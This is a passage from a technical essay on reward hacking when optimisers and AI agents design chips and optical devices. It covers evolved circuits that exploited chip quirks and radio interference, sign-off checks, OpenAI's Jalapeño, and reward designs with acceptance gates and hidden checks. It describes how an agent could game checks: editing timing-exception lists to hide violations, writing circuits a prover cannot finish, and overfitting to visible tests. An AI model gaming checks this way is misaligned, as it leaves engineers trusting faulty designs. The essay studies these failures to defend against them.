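The agent had evidently not learned a trick that worked only without wiring, because a policy that depended on the schematic simulator's errors should have failed when those errors disappeared. But the agent could see the layout simulator's results after every step and adjust the design in response. The test therefore shows that its skill at adjusting a circuit transferred, but it does not show that designs finished on the schematic would have met their targets in layout. Settaluri and colleagues found that the two simulators could differ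 considerably on the same design. Forty successes with no failures are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, and the team did not manufacture any of the amplifiers.

Success on one amplifier does not guarantee success on others. *EasySize* (2025) reports that AutoCkt's success rate ranged from zero to 73% across three other amplifier tasks, each in three technologies. These failures happened in the same kind of simulator that supplied the reward, so they suggest that the agent optimised too weakly and provide little evidence about whether it exploited anything.

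More capable agents may be a harder test. *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* (Zewe, 2026) reports that an MIT method called SLIC uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of revision to train a small language model, which then designs analog circuits as well as or better than much larger models. Researchers could apply the test suggested earlier for placement agents by simulating designs from successive points in training, with and without wiring, and checking whether the difference grows. At AutoCkt's 91 seconds per layout simulation, a few hundred checks would take a few hours on a handful of machines.

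## Does scoring designs on real hardware solve the problem?

A physical device leaves out no physics, so measuring one removes the simulator's errors from the score. Researchers in evolvable hardware, which designs circuits by evolutionary search, have scored designs this way since the 1990s, and they had reason to distrust simulation. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Koza and others evolved many analog circuits in the simulator SPICE but could not build them, because the designs relied on behaviour such as extremely high currents.

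Each score measured on real hardware came from one device in one room, and the search often found circuits that worked only on that device in that room.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

The classic experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), used an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's logic cells. A signal crosses one cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 10 kHz wave lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

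A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and which neighbours it took input from. The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, it loaded every string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating parents from the current generation. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents, and the best string produced, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one.

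To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, and S₁ and S₁₀ are the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the two tones. A plain wire from input to output should score zero, because both waves are high half the time. But the integrator read the two tones slightly differently, and with equal scaling constants for both, the search got stuck on useless circuits that merely copied their input. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. His final values, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, imply that the integrator read a plain wire about 0.7% higher at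 1 kHz. Using a real chip avoided simulator errors, but the search still exploited an error in the measuring equipment.

With the corrected score, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input at generation 220. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect apart from rare stray pulses, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, of which the 250,000 five-second tests accounted for about two.

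### Cells with no wires to the output

Thompson tested which cells mattered by freezing them at constant values, one after another, and leaving each one frozen if performance did not drop. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells, but some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of these in the top-left corner had a slight effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Freezing another, which also had two active signals passing through it, severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

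A simulator that treats cells as ideal logic gates would have predicted that freezing them made no difference. Still, the circuit did what Thompson wanted on this chip, so it was not a reward hack. It even handled tones that were not used in the scoring, giving one steady output for all tones below 1.6 kHz and the other for all tones above 4.5 kHz.

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. When Thompson warmed the case to 43 °C with a light bulb, the circuit's output was no longer steady for the 10 kHz tone. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open, the output was no longer steady for the 1 kHz tone.

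Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When Thompson moved the adapted population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region performed worse, but another worked perfectly.

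### A radio in place of an oscillator

Thompson's score measured the right behaviour, but on too few devices. A design can also get a high measured score while behaving wrongly on the original device. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, without the capacitor that normally sets an oscillator's timing.

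Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. Let a be the output's amplitude, f its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of those samples, and k a constant. The score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\Big)$$

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and a alone at or below that. The 60 Hz limit was there to stop circuits from earning credit for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

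Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The frequency of these weak signals fluctuated rapidly, but they were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to score well. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains but not from the computers.

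This is reward hacking in the broad sense, since the score rose even though the design was not the intended oscillator, and it happened without a simulator.

How an instrument samples a signal can create another loophole. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that oscillators evolved on FPGAs met their goal by producing a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target frequency, that the instrument registered as the target. For example, an instrument that takes 1,000 samples a second gets the same samples from a 1,100 Hz wave as from a 100 Hz one, so both score perfectly if the target is 100 Hz. Layzell's set-up avoided this error by converting the frequency to a voltage before sampling.

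Even circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on a cheap modern FPGA and found it similarly fragile.

| Change after evolution | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones | frequency changed by up to 30% | Bird and Layzell |
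| Unplugging a soldering iron on a nearby bench | some circuits stopped oscillating | Bird and Layzell |
| Unplugging the oscilloscope that measured the circuit | circuit stopped working | Bird and Layzell |
| Loading the circuit onto three other chips of the same model | no output on two, about 30 kHz on the third | Whitley and colleagues |
| Heating the chip to 62 °C | frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, then the output died | Whitley and colleagues |
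| Cooling the chip to 7 °C | no output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up | Whitley and colleagues |

The oscilloscope had been giving the circuit a path to ground. The soldering iron's effect is harder to explain. Once reloaded, the circuit worked again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order, so it probably depended on electrical charge left behind by that sequence.

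Some variation between chips is normal. When Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. The oscillator still ran on all four, unlike the evolved circuit.

### Scoring on several devices

The arithmetic of picking a winner applies here with a different kind of error. Write a measured score as

$$s = q + d + n,$$

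where q is the design's average quality over all the devices and conditions it will meet, d is how unusually well it suits this device in this room, and n is random measurement noise. Repeating the measurement averages out n but leaves d unchanged, so the search goes on favouring designs with a large d.

Averaging scores over several devices reduces d. In the earlier example of 10,000 designs, where quality and error had the same spread, the winner was worth 2.72 on average. If all the error is specific to the device, scoring every design on four devices halves the error's spread and raises the winner's average worth to 3.44. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the devices share, such as those caused by radio signals that reach all four boards in the same room.

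Thompson planned to test every circuit in parallel on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Gordon and Bentley describe the trial that followed, which used five FPGAs at the extremes of the intended conditions. Thompson started from the population evolved earlier, and some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Thompson and Layzell later returned to the tone task in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

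Success on a few chips is weak evidence that a design will work on the rest. A design that fails on 45% of chips still has about a one in 20 chance of working on five randomly chosen chips that played no part in its selection. Success on the chips used for scoring is even weaker evidence, because the search has picked designs that suit those chips.

Varied tests also do not always produce a general design. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with Miller and Thomson's attempts to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson scored circuits on a new random selection of inputs in every generation, but never got one that multiplied correctly in general.

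Stoica and others tried scoring some circuits in each generation in simulation and the rest in hardware, which penalises designs that work in only one of the two. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and in hardware, which would make the optimiser a tool for finding the simulator's errors.

### When fitting one device is the aim

Overfitting to a device does no harm if the result will only run on that device. Analog parts vary slightly from one copy to the next, and Gordon and Bentley describe a system that used evolution to tune mobile phone radio filters individually after manufacture. This allowed cheaper components and raised the share of usable parts. Whitley and colleagues cite similar work that adjusted the clock timing of finished chips. Such tuning still has to allow for changes in temperature and supply voltage, or a phone that passes at the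 factory could fail outdoors.

Another option is to repeat the search when conditions change. Tech Briefs reports a proposal for space electronics that would redesign themselves in place, at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. According to I-Connect007, researchers at the University of Twente used artificial evolution to configure networks of gold nanoparticles for computing tasks, which took less than an hour.

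These examples all change the settings of existing hardware. If every new design has to be manufactured, the best case is a device small enough to fit on a chip in large numbers. Witt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimise light couplers this small, so they could measure more than a thousand designs in each round.

### Why chip designers cannot score most designs this way

Custom chips take months to manufacture. At 12 weeks a run, Thompson's 5,000 generations would have taken more than 1,100 years, even if all 50 circuits in each generation were made in the same run.

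Loading the design onto an FPGA avoids the wait and helps find wrong outputs, because an FPGA can run the planned chip's logic, often much faster than a simulator can. But the measured power, speed and area would be those of the FPGA, whose ready-made cells and wires are very different from the chip's custom layout. An agent rewarded for those figures would learn to design for the FPGA.

Reprogrammable hardware has practical limits too. Layzell's board took less than a millisecond to load a circuit, but Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds per upload. For 100 generations of 50 circuits, the uploads alone take almost five hours. They could not speed this up by splitting the circuits among several FPGAs, because a circuit's score would then depend partly on which chip it ran on. Some devices also wear out. Gordon and Bentley mention a programmable chip that failed after roughly 10,000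 rewrites, which led its users to score circuits in simulation instead. Thompson's 250,000 tests would have worn out about 25 such chips.

As a compromise, engineers can manufacture a test chip of sample structures, measure them and refit the simulator to the results, so that one manufacturing run makes the scores of many later designs more accurate. Gostimirovic and colleagues did this for optical devices, training their model of the manufacturing process on microscope images of test patterns. But the refitted model is reliable only for shapes similar to the samples, and an optimiser may produce shapes that are not. Engineers can then manufacture some of these new designs and refit the model again, but at 12 weeks a run they can do this only about four times a year.

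### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Except for the light couplers, the experiments described here used evolutionary search or something close to it, not reinforcement learning. The basic problem also applies to reinforcement learning, because any method that selects designs by their measured scores will favour those that suit the test device. Reinforcement learning can use physical measurements as directly as evolution can. Both need only a score, whereas the gradient methods common in optics need equations to calculate how each design change would affect the score.

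The experiments are weaker evidence of what a trained policy would learn. Each evolved circuit was a single solution to a single task, and nobody tested whether the search had learned anything it could reuse on another task. A policy trained on many tasks at one test bench might well learn to exploit a radio signal that was always present. It would gain less from exploiting a quirk of one cell if its designs were repeatedly placed on different cells.

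An agent that writes ordinary RTL can also exploit fewer physical quirks. Gordon and Bentley explain that a clocked digital circuit uses its voltages only after they have settled at clear 0s and 1s, so a correct design works on any chip operated within the manufacturer's stated conditions. Thompson deliberately removed the clock to give evolution more freedom, which made the small circuit possible but also let it depend on the peculiarities of one chip. Agents that size analog transistors or shape antennas lack this protection because they adjust physical quantities directly.

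## How do chip companies check a design before manufacture, and what do the checks miss?

Sign-off is the last chance to find a design that will perform worse than its simulations predict before the company pays to manufacture it. It is most useful when the checks use different software from the tools that optimised the design. This is true whether the design came from an engineer, a commercial placer or a trained agent.

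### Separate tools and step-by-step proofs

A layout tool recalculates timing many thousands of times, so it uses a quick approximation. At sign-off, engineers use a separate program to calculate the resistance and capacitance of the wires in the finished layout, then pass the results to a slower, more accurate timing tool. If the layout tool chose an arrangement because its approximation underestimated a delay, there is no particular reason to expect the sign-off calculation to repeat the error.

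The two calculations are only partly independent, though. Both usually take their gate delays from the same library, so an error in that library affects both. The same company may also sell both programs and reuse code between them.

Synthesis, the addition of test circuits and last-minute repairs all rewrite the network of gates. After each major transformation, engineers run equivalence checking to test whether the circuit still does the same job. The checker pairs each register in the old version with one in the new version, and a solver searches for inputs that would make the logic feeding the two registers give different results. If there are none, and the paired registers start with the same values, the two circuits behave alike at every clock tick. The checker doesn't have to follow the circuit over time, so the method works even on chips with millions of registers.

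Equivalence checking is much harder to apply when a rewrite changes the registers, as in the counter that shrank from 28 bits to 21. The checker then has to reason across many clock cycles and may run out of time. The chain of proofs also starts from the RTL, so if an agent wrote faulty RTL, every later proof will only confirm that the gates have the same fault.

### One path at four corners

Suppose a signal has to travel from one register to the next on a chip with a 1-gigahertz clock, which has a period of 1,000 picoseconds. The engineers set aside 50 picoseconds for irregularities in the clock, so the slack is

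$$\text{slack} = 950 - \text{gate delay} - \text{wire delay}.$$

The following delays are invented, but they change between corners in a realistic way:

| Corner | Gate delay (ps) | Wire delay (ps) | Slack (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical transistors, normal voltage | 700 | 150 | +100 |
| Typical transistors, low voltage | 805 | 150 | −5 |
| Slow transistors, low voltage, high-resistance wires | 910 | 180 | −140 |
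| Fast transistors, high voltage, low-resistance wires | 490 | 135 | +325 |

The path is well within its time limit at the typical corner but exceeds it by 140 picoseconds at the slow corner. The engineers could slow the clock to about 877 megahertz or use faster gates, which take more area and power.

An agent rewarded for small area, with timing checked only at the typical corner, would do the opposite. It could increase its reward by switching to smaller, slower gates until it had used up the spare 100 picoseconds. The design would still pass at the typical corner, with zero slack. At the slow corner, the gates would now take 1,040 picoseconds and the slack would fall to −270 picoseconds, so the chip would be reliable only up to about 787 megahertz.

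Hold violations are most likely at the fast corner. Suppose that at the typical corner, a signal takes 100 picoseconds to travel from one register to another nearby. The clock tick reaches the second register 70 picoseconds after it reaches the first, and the old value must then stay in place for another 20. The new value must therefore take at least 90 picoseconds to arrive, so it passes with 10 to spare. At the fast corner, the signal takes only 70 picoseconds, but the minimum falls only to 77 because the clock wires speed up less than the gates do. The new value arrives 7 picoseconds too early.

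Three kinds of transistor, three voltages, three temperatures and five assumptions about the wires already make 135 corners. Companies often check only the corners they expect to be worst. Choosing them takes some care because heat usually slows a circuit, but at low supply voltages transistors can be slowest in the cold.

### Waivers and measured chips

Checkers report many violations that turn out to be harmless. An engineer can request a waiver, an instruction to ignore a particular violation. Careful companies require a written reason and a second engineer's approval. A waiver that covers too much can hide violations nobody has reviewed.

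Timing exceptions carry the same risk. If the circuit does not use a result until the second clock tick, an engineer can add an exception that tells the timing tool to allow two clock periods instead of one. In the example, this changes the slack at the slow corner from −140 to +860 picoseconds. The exception is correct if the circuit does wait. Otherwise it hides a fault, and an ordinary timing run does not check whether the circuit waits. An agent that could edit the list of exceptions could clear every setup violation without changing the circuit.

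When manufactured chips come back, engineers compare measurements of them with the model's predictions, a practice called silicon correlation. Many chips contain ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch continuously at a speed that depends on the gates' delay. If the model predicted 2.00 gigahertz and the oscillators average 1.90, the gates are about 5% slower than expected. The company can then correct the model or widen its margins for the next design. As with the test chips described earlier, the correction may not hold for an unusual new circuit.

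### How often the first version fails

Even with all these checks, most chips are manufactured more than once before they enter production. Siemens, which sells EDA software, surveys engineers about this every two years with the Wilson Research Group. In the latest edition, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on chips other than FPGAs reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens had earlier reported 24% for 2022 and about 30% over the previous two decades.

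The drop since 2024 is probably too large to be chance. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, published on Siemens' training site, had 320 respondents on such projects, so 5% is about 16 people. A random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. But the sample includes an especially large number of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips, so part of the drop may be due to who answered.

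Comparisons with the years before 2024 are less reliable. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and then switched to a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* contradicts this, describing the 2024 sample as coming from industry lists.

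Siemens also has an interest in the result, since companies that worry about failed chips may buy more verification tools. It left its account team's customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias. It has used the 2024 figure in *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, an article about carmakers, cloud companies and other businesses that have begun designing their own chips.

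Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, or repeat rounds of manufacture. SemiWiki reports that they accounted for about half of the failures in the survey's 2022 edition. Siemens' 2026 summary also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but gives no percentages. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in 2024 logic errors were stable or becoming less common, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing. An older Siemens edition attributed falling success to signals that travelled too fast or too slowly, voltage drops in the power wiring, and problems where analog and digital circuits meet.

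These causes need different remedies. More accurate timing software would not help with a logic error, and equivalence checking would not find a voltage drop. Some faults appear only when parts that work correctly on their own are combined. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail even after its blocks have passed their formal checks and its software has started up on an emulator. Adding more checks is also difficult because verification already takes about half of project time and most projects are behind schedule.

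Respins are so common that a respin of an AI-assisted chip is very weak evidence of reward hacking. To show reward hacking, investigators would have to trace the fault to a design choice that had raised the agent's score.

### Do the checks hold against an optimiser?

Companies base their safety margins on past designs, and an optimiser can use up a margin that was more than enough for those designs. Suppose a timing tool's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2% of the delay, and the company sets the clock 5% slower than the tool predicts. A design chosen without regard to its score will then be too slow for that clock about 0.6% of the time.

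Now let an agent try 1,000 versions of the circuit, whose real delays also have a standard deviation of 2%, and keep the one with the shortest predicted delay. By the earlier formula for the winner's error, the tool underestimates the delay of that version by

$$3.24 \times \frac{2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}} \approx 4.6\%$$

on average. This uses up nearly all of the margin. A second tool can restore much of the protection if the company uses it to set the clock:

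| Choice of design | Tool that sets the clock | Chance that the design is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| One version, chosen at random | The first tool | 0.6% |
| Best of 1,000 by the first tool | The first tool | 39% |
| Best of 1,000 by the first tool | A second tool that shares half of the error variance | 8% |
| Best of 1,000 by the first tool | A second tool with unrelated errors | 0.6% |

The second tool helps less if the agent can keep submitting designs until one passes, because the search then selects for that tool's errors too.

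One reply is that commercial placers and routers have optimised against timing and design-rule checks for decades. Engineers also routinely repair sign-off violations and rerun the checks until the design passes. Many of the chips that companies have measured were designed this way, so today's margins already allow for a good deal of optimisation.

This precedent is reassuring for placement agents, which do much the same job as those tools. It is weaker for an agent that writes RTL, because that agent can also change what the circuit does. A new kind of optimiser may also produce unusual circuits for which the old margins are too small, and the company would find out only after measuring some of them.

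Chip companies are also adopting AI to check designs. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 2026 survey's respondents use it for verification beyond the trial stage, although only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. Its main uses include finding the causes of bugs and writing tests. If the same model writes a circuit and its tests, one misreading of the specification could lead to both a wrong circuit and a test that accepts it.

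### What is known about Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is a prominent recent example of AI-assisted design. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which helped turn the design into silicon, and Celestica, which contributed the boards and racks. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the whole project at about 16 months, from hiring the first team to tape-out in November 2025.

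In an interview quoted in the blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers gave the model components they had already optimised, and it used a lot of computing power to search for better parameters. This made the components much smaller and saved weeks of work. Brockman did not think any of the improvements were beyond human designers. One was already twentieth on the engineers' list, and they would have needed at least another month to get to it.

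The blog post concludes that the model worked only on physical layout, but later accounts suggest that the model may also have changed the chip's logic. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping to optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team used an internal AI model together with XLS, a language for describing hardware.

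According to OpenAI figures reported by Shan and colleagues, AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and the area of the units that process many numbers at once by 8%. The AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the initial ones. OpenAI did not make clear what manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature it assumed. As the timing example shows, a block that has to meet its deadline only at the typical corner can use smaller gates, so the areas are comparable only if both versions had to meet the same deadlines at the same corners.

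OpenAI has disclosed less about checking. It credits AI with shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions equivalence proofs for the AI-optimised circuits, the number of corners or any waivers. Equivalence proofs would be especially informative because multipliers are among the hardest circuits for equivalence checkers to verify.

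The manufactured chips provide some evidence that the circuits work. Engineering samples ran at the planned production frequency and power, and OpenAI measured at most 550 watts of sustained power on the workloads it tested, below the 700-watt rating. Shan and colleagues confirmed that language models running on Jalapeño scored about as well on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, as they did on Nvidia chips. A badly broken multiplier would probably have lowered those scores, but an error that occurs only on very rare inputs might not have.

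Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5% of measurements. It helps engineers test software before running it on the chip. Its accuracy is good evidence for its predictions of how fast programs will run, but not for the area and timing estimates that guided the AI's search.

These results came from the first manufactured version, A0. By August 2026 a second version, B0, was already being manufactured, with about 25% better performance per watt. If the production chips are B0, Jalapeño would not count as a first-silicon success, even though public accounts describe B0 as an improvement and report no fault in A0 that required it.

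## Which changes to the reward and the training reduce the problem?

Engineers can reject a bad design at sign-off, but the policy that produced it will keep producing similar ones. To change the policy, engineers have to change the reward or the training conditions.

### Pass first, then score

An acceptance gate is a check that a design must pass before any improvement in its score counts as reward. Write G₁ to Gₖ for the results of k checks, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward is then

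$$r = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_k \times \text{improvement}.$$

A gate that multiplies the reward by zero when a circuit fails equivalence checking works better than subtracting a penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the faulty audio rewrite, which saved 34.9% of the area, would still receive a reward of about 0.15, so the model could gain reward by breaking the circuit.

SiliconGym can check ports, starting values and equivalence, and these checks rejected 31 of 54 apparent area savings. But Zhang and colleagues' two training runs for power, area and delay used only simulation and synthesis, so they do not show how training with the stricter checks would affect a policy.

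Gates take time to run, and they can reject correct designs or pass faulty ones. If a proof that runs out of time counts as a failure, the agent learns to avoid circuits that are hard to prove correct, such as multipliers, but if it counts as a pass, the agent gains by writing circuits that the prover cannot finish checking. Engineers can test a gate by running it on designs they know are faulty. Zhang and colleagues report that 24 of the 3,470 task definitions in SiliconGym's catalogue have passed all five of their qualification checks, which include this test.

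A gate also gives the agent no reason to do more than pass. In one of HORIZON's tasks, the agent wrote test inputs for existing circuits, and the loop for each circuit ended as soon as the benchmark accepted the result. Yu and colleagues report that every task passed, although the tests exercised only 97.9% of each design on average.

Early in training, an agent may produce no passing designs, and it can't learn if every design earns zero reward. Penalties that disappear once a design meets a requirement can guide the agent towards meeting it. Ma and colleagues used such penalties to repair the reward for their one-way optical device, which had scored well while letting almost no light through in either direction. Each penalty applied only while the device missed a target, such as at least 80% forward transmission or at most 10% reflection. In simulation, the resulting device let through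 82.8% of the light forward and 0.22% backward, compared with 43.8% and 0.23% without the penalties. The penalties need large enough weights, or the optimiser will settle on a design that scores better but slightly violates a requirement.

### Keeping the final score separate

Yu and colleagues recommend keeping repair feedback separate from the final score, and they suggest several hidden checks for that score. Randomised tests would catch a circuit that works only on the inputs used during its repair. An independent reference model would catch errors in the expected answers, and a second simulator would catch designs that rely on one simulator's quirks. The researchers also suggest formal equivalence checks and a record of the feedback the agent used.

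As described earlier, hidden tests rejected many designs in *AIChipBench*. Some evidence about what happens in training comes from experiments on ordinary software in *The Verification Horizon*, where 60% of the model's attempts passed the final check. Reviewers' software flagged 30% of the attempts for overfitting to visible tests, and only 52% of those passed. Of the attempts that retrieved an existing solution, 72% passed. This suggests that overfitting to the visible tests helped little, while retrieving a solution did help, although the model may also have overfitted more often on harder tasks.

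SiliconGym keeps its reference tests where the agent cannot read them, but their results still set the reward, so training can favour designs that exploit whatever the tests fail to check. Researchers therefore need some checks whose results never affect training.

Those checks become less reliable the more designers use them to choose between runs. Suppose 20 training runs are equally good and the hidden score has random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The run with the highest hidden score will look about 1.9 points better than it is, which is an example of the optimiser's curse. *The Verification Horizon* argues more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so designers have to keep revising it.

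### Slower rewards: the case of PrefixRL

NVIDIA's PrefixRL allows a direct comparison between a quick reward and a slower, more accurate one. Its agents design adders, which are circuits that add two binary numbers. An adder has to work out at every position whether a 1 carries over from the positions below. A prefix circuit does this by combining results from neighbouring groups of positions. With four positions, it can combine them one after another, which takes three operations in a row. It can also combine the top two and the bottom two at the same time, which takes four operations in total but only two in a row.

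Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained agents to add or delete one operation at a time, with a reward for each reduction in area and delay. Some agents learned from a simple estimate in which every operation has an area of 1 and a delay of

$$1 + 0.5 \times (\text{number of operations that use its result}).$$

Not counting the inputs or whatever reads the outputs, the serial circuit has an area of 3 and a delay of 4, and the more parallel one has an area of 4 and a delay of 3.

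For the other agents, an open-source synthesis tool built every circuit at four timing targets, and the reward was based on the resulting gates. The tool resizes gates, copies them and inserts extra ones to drive heavily loaded wires, and the estimate includes none of these changes.

The agents trained on the estimate beat the best 32-bit adders from an earlier simulated-annealing method when judged by that estimate, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay. After synthesis, this lead disappeared, and a textbook adder published in 1960 and the adders from an older search could reach a shorter delay with less area. The agents trained with synthesis in the loop produced the best synthesised circuits.

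Both groups of agents had the same task and learning method, so the reward probably caused the difference. The annealed adders also did badly after synthesis, which suggests that the estimate would mislead any strong optimiser. The comparison covers only finished designs, so it does not show whether the real quality of the first group's adders fell during training as their scores rose.

Roy and colleagues also tested seven of the synthesis-trained adders in a commercial tool with an 8-nanometre cell library, neither of which the agents had trained with. These adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own at all but the tightest of 12 timing targets, so the agents had learned something more general than the open-source tool's errors.

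Training took half a million steps and about five days, with 192 synthesis processes running in parallel. Synthesising one 64-bit adder at the four targets took about 36 seconds, and larger designs would take much longer. Yu and colleagues mention a related project that evolves logic-solving software, where one full evaluation took about two hours on some 800 machines.

A more accurate reward can still be incomplete. PrefixRL's reward omitted power, because simulating it would have taken too long, and assumed that all inputs arrive at the same time. In a real processor, some inputs arrive late, and a different adder might then be faster.

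### Designing for the worst version

When the factory is the main source of error, the reward can include several versions of the same shape. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, review a method of this kind that they introduced in 2011. The program first blurs the design, so that each point has a density ρ̃ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then sharpens the picture again with a threshold η:

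$$H_\eta(\tilde\rho) = \frac{\tanh(\beta\eta) + \tanh(\beta(\tilde\rho-\eta))}{\tanh(\beta\eta) + \tanh(\beta(1-\eta))}.$$

When β is large, points with a density above η become solid and the rest become empty. A high threshold gives an eroded design, with slightly too little material everywhere, and a low one gives a dilated design, with slightly too much. The nominal design, the one that goes to the factory, uses a threshold in between. If J is a cost such as flexibility, the optimiser solves

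$$\min_\rho \; \max\{\,J(\rho_{\text{eroded}}),\; J(\rho_{\text{nominal}}),\; J(\rho_{\text{dilated}})\,\}.$$

With thresholds of 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, for example, a thin bridge of material with a density of 0.6 after blurring exists in the nominal and dilated designs but vanishes from the eroded one. If the device needs the bridge, its worst-case score falls sharply, and the optimiser has to thicken the bridge. Two squares that touch only at a corner also separate when eroded. Lazarov and colleagues report that the method removed such one-point hinges from small flexible mechanisms.

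Robust designs usually perform somewhat worse as drawn. In the same review, a bracket optimised for the worst case was about 1% more flexible as drawn than one optimised without variation. Simulating all three versions can also triple the computation, as *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) notes. Some designs need fewer simulations. A bracket with less material is always more flexible, so its eroded version is always the worst and the program need only simulate that one. Some work still optimises the worst of all three versions, such as *Constrained Allen-Cahn phase-field topology optimization of flexoelectric devices* (2026), which designs parts that turn bending into electricity.

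This method adds or removes the same amount everywhere, whereas real etching varies from place to place. Ma and colleagues call the method oversimplified and say it makes optical devices only slightly more robust. Lazarov and colleagues found that uneven etching has little effect on many mechanical designs but can greatly affect devices that guide waves.

The number of simulations grows quickly as more kinds of variation are added. Three lithography settings, three temperatures and three etching thresholds make 27 combinations, and Ma and colleagues' one-way device would need 54 simulations at each step. They instead simulated the nominal case, six cases that each changed one factor, and one especially bad case found with a quick calculation. The resulting device had a backward-to-forward ratio of 0.0026, compared with 0.0136 for the one designed with all 27 combinations (lower is better).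 Ma and colleagues suggest that the full set gives too much weight to unlikely extremes. They also judged the devices by average performance, which favours a method that gives those extremes less weight.

If a robustness test covers only a few cases, an optimiser can hack the test itself by tuning the design to exactly those cases. Lazarov and colleagues describe designs that worked at the sampled points but not between them. For example, a filter checked at −5, 0 and +5 nanometres could have one narrow peak for each and fail at +2.

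Analog designers face a similar choice about how many corners to simulate. *AnalogScout* (2026) states the usual problem as minimising power at the typical corner while meeting every specification at every corner. With 30 corners, each candidate needs 30 sets of simulations. Some methods save time by simulating only the current worst corners, but they could miss a corner that becomes the worst as the design changes.

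### Learning what the factory does

Gostimirovic and colleagues trained a neural network on images of manufactured shapes to predict how a layout will turn out, instead of choosing erosion and dilation by hand. An optimiser can then score the predicted shape rather than the drawn one. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Photonic Device Development* (2025) points out that this kind of correction requires no change to the manufacturing process and no confidential data from the factory. The same review describes a system for designing devices such as thin-film optical filters, in which a network trained on fabrication data helps a second network choose layouts less prone to manufacturing errors.

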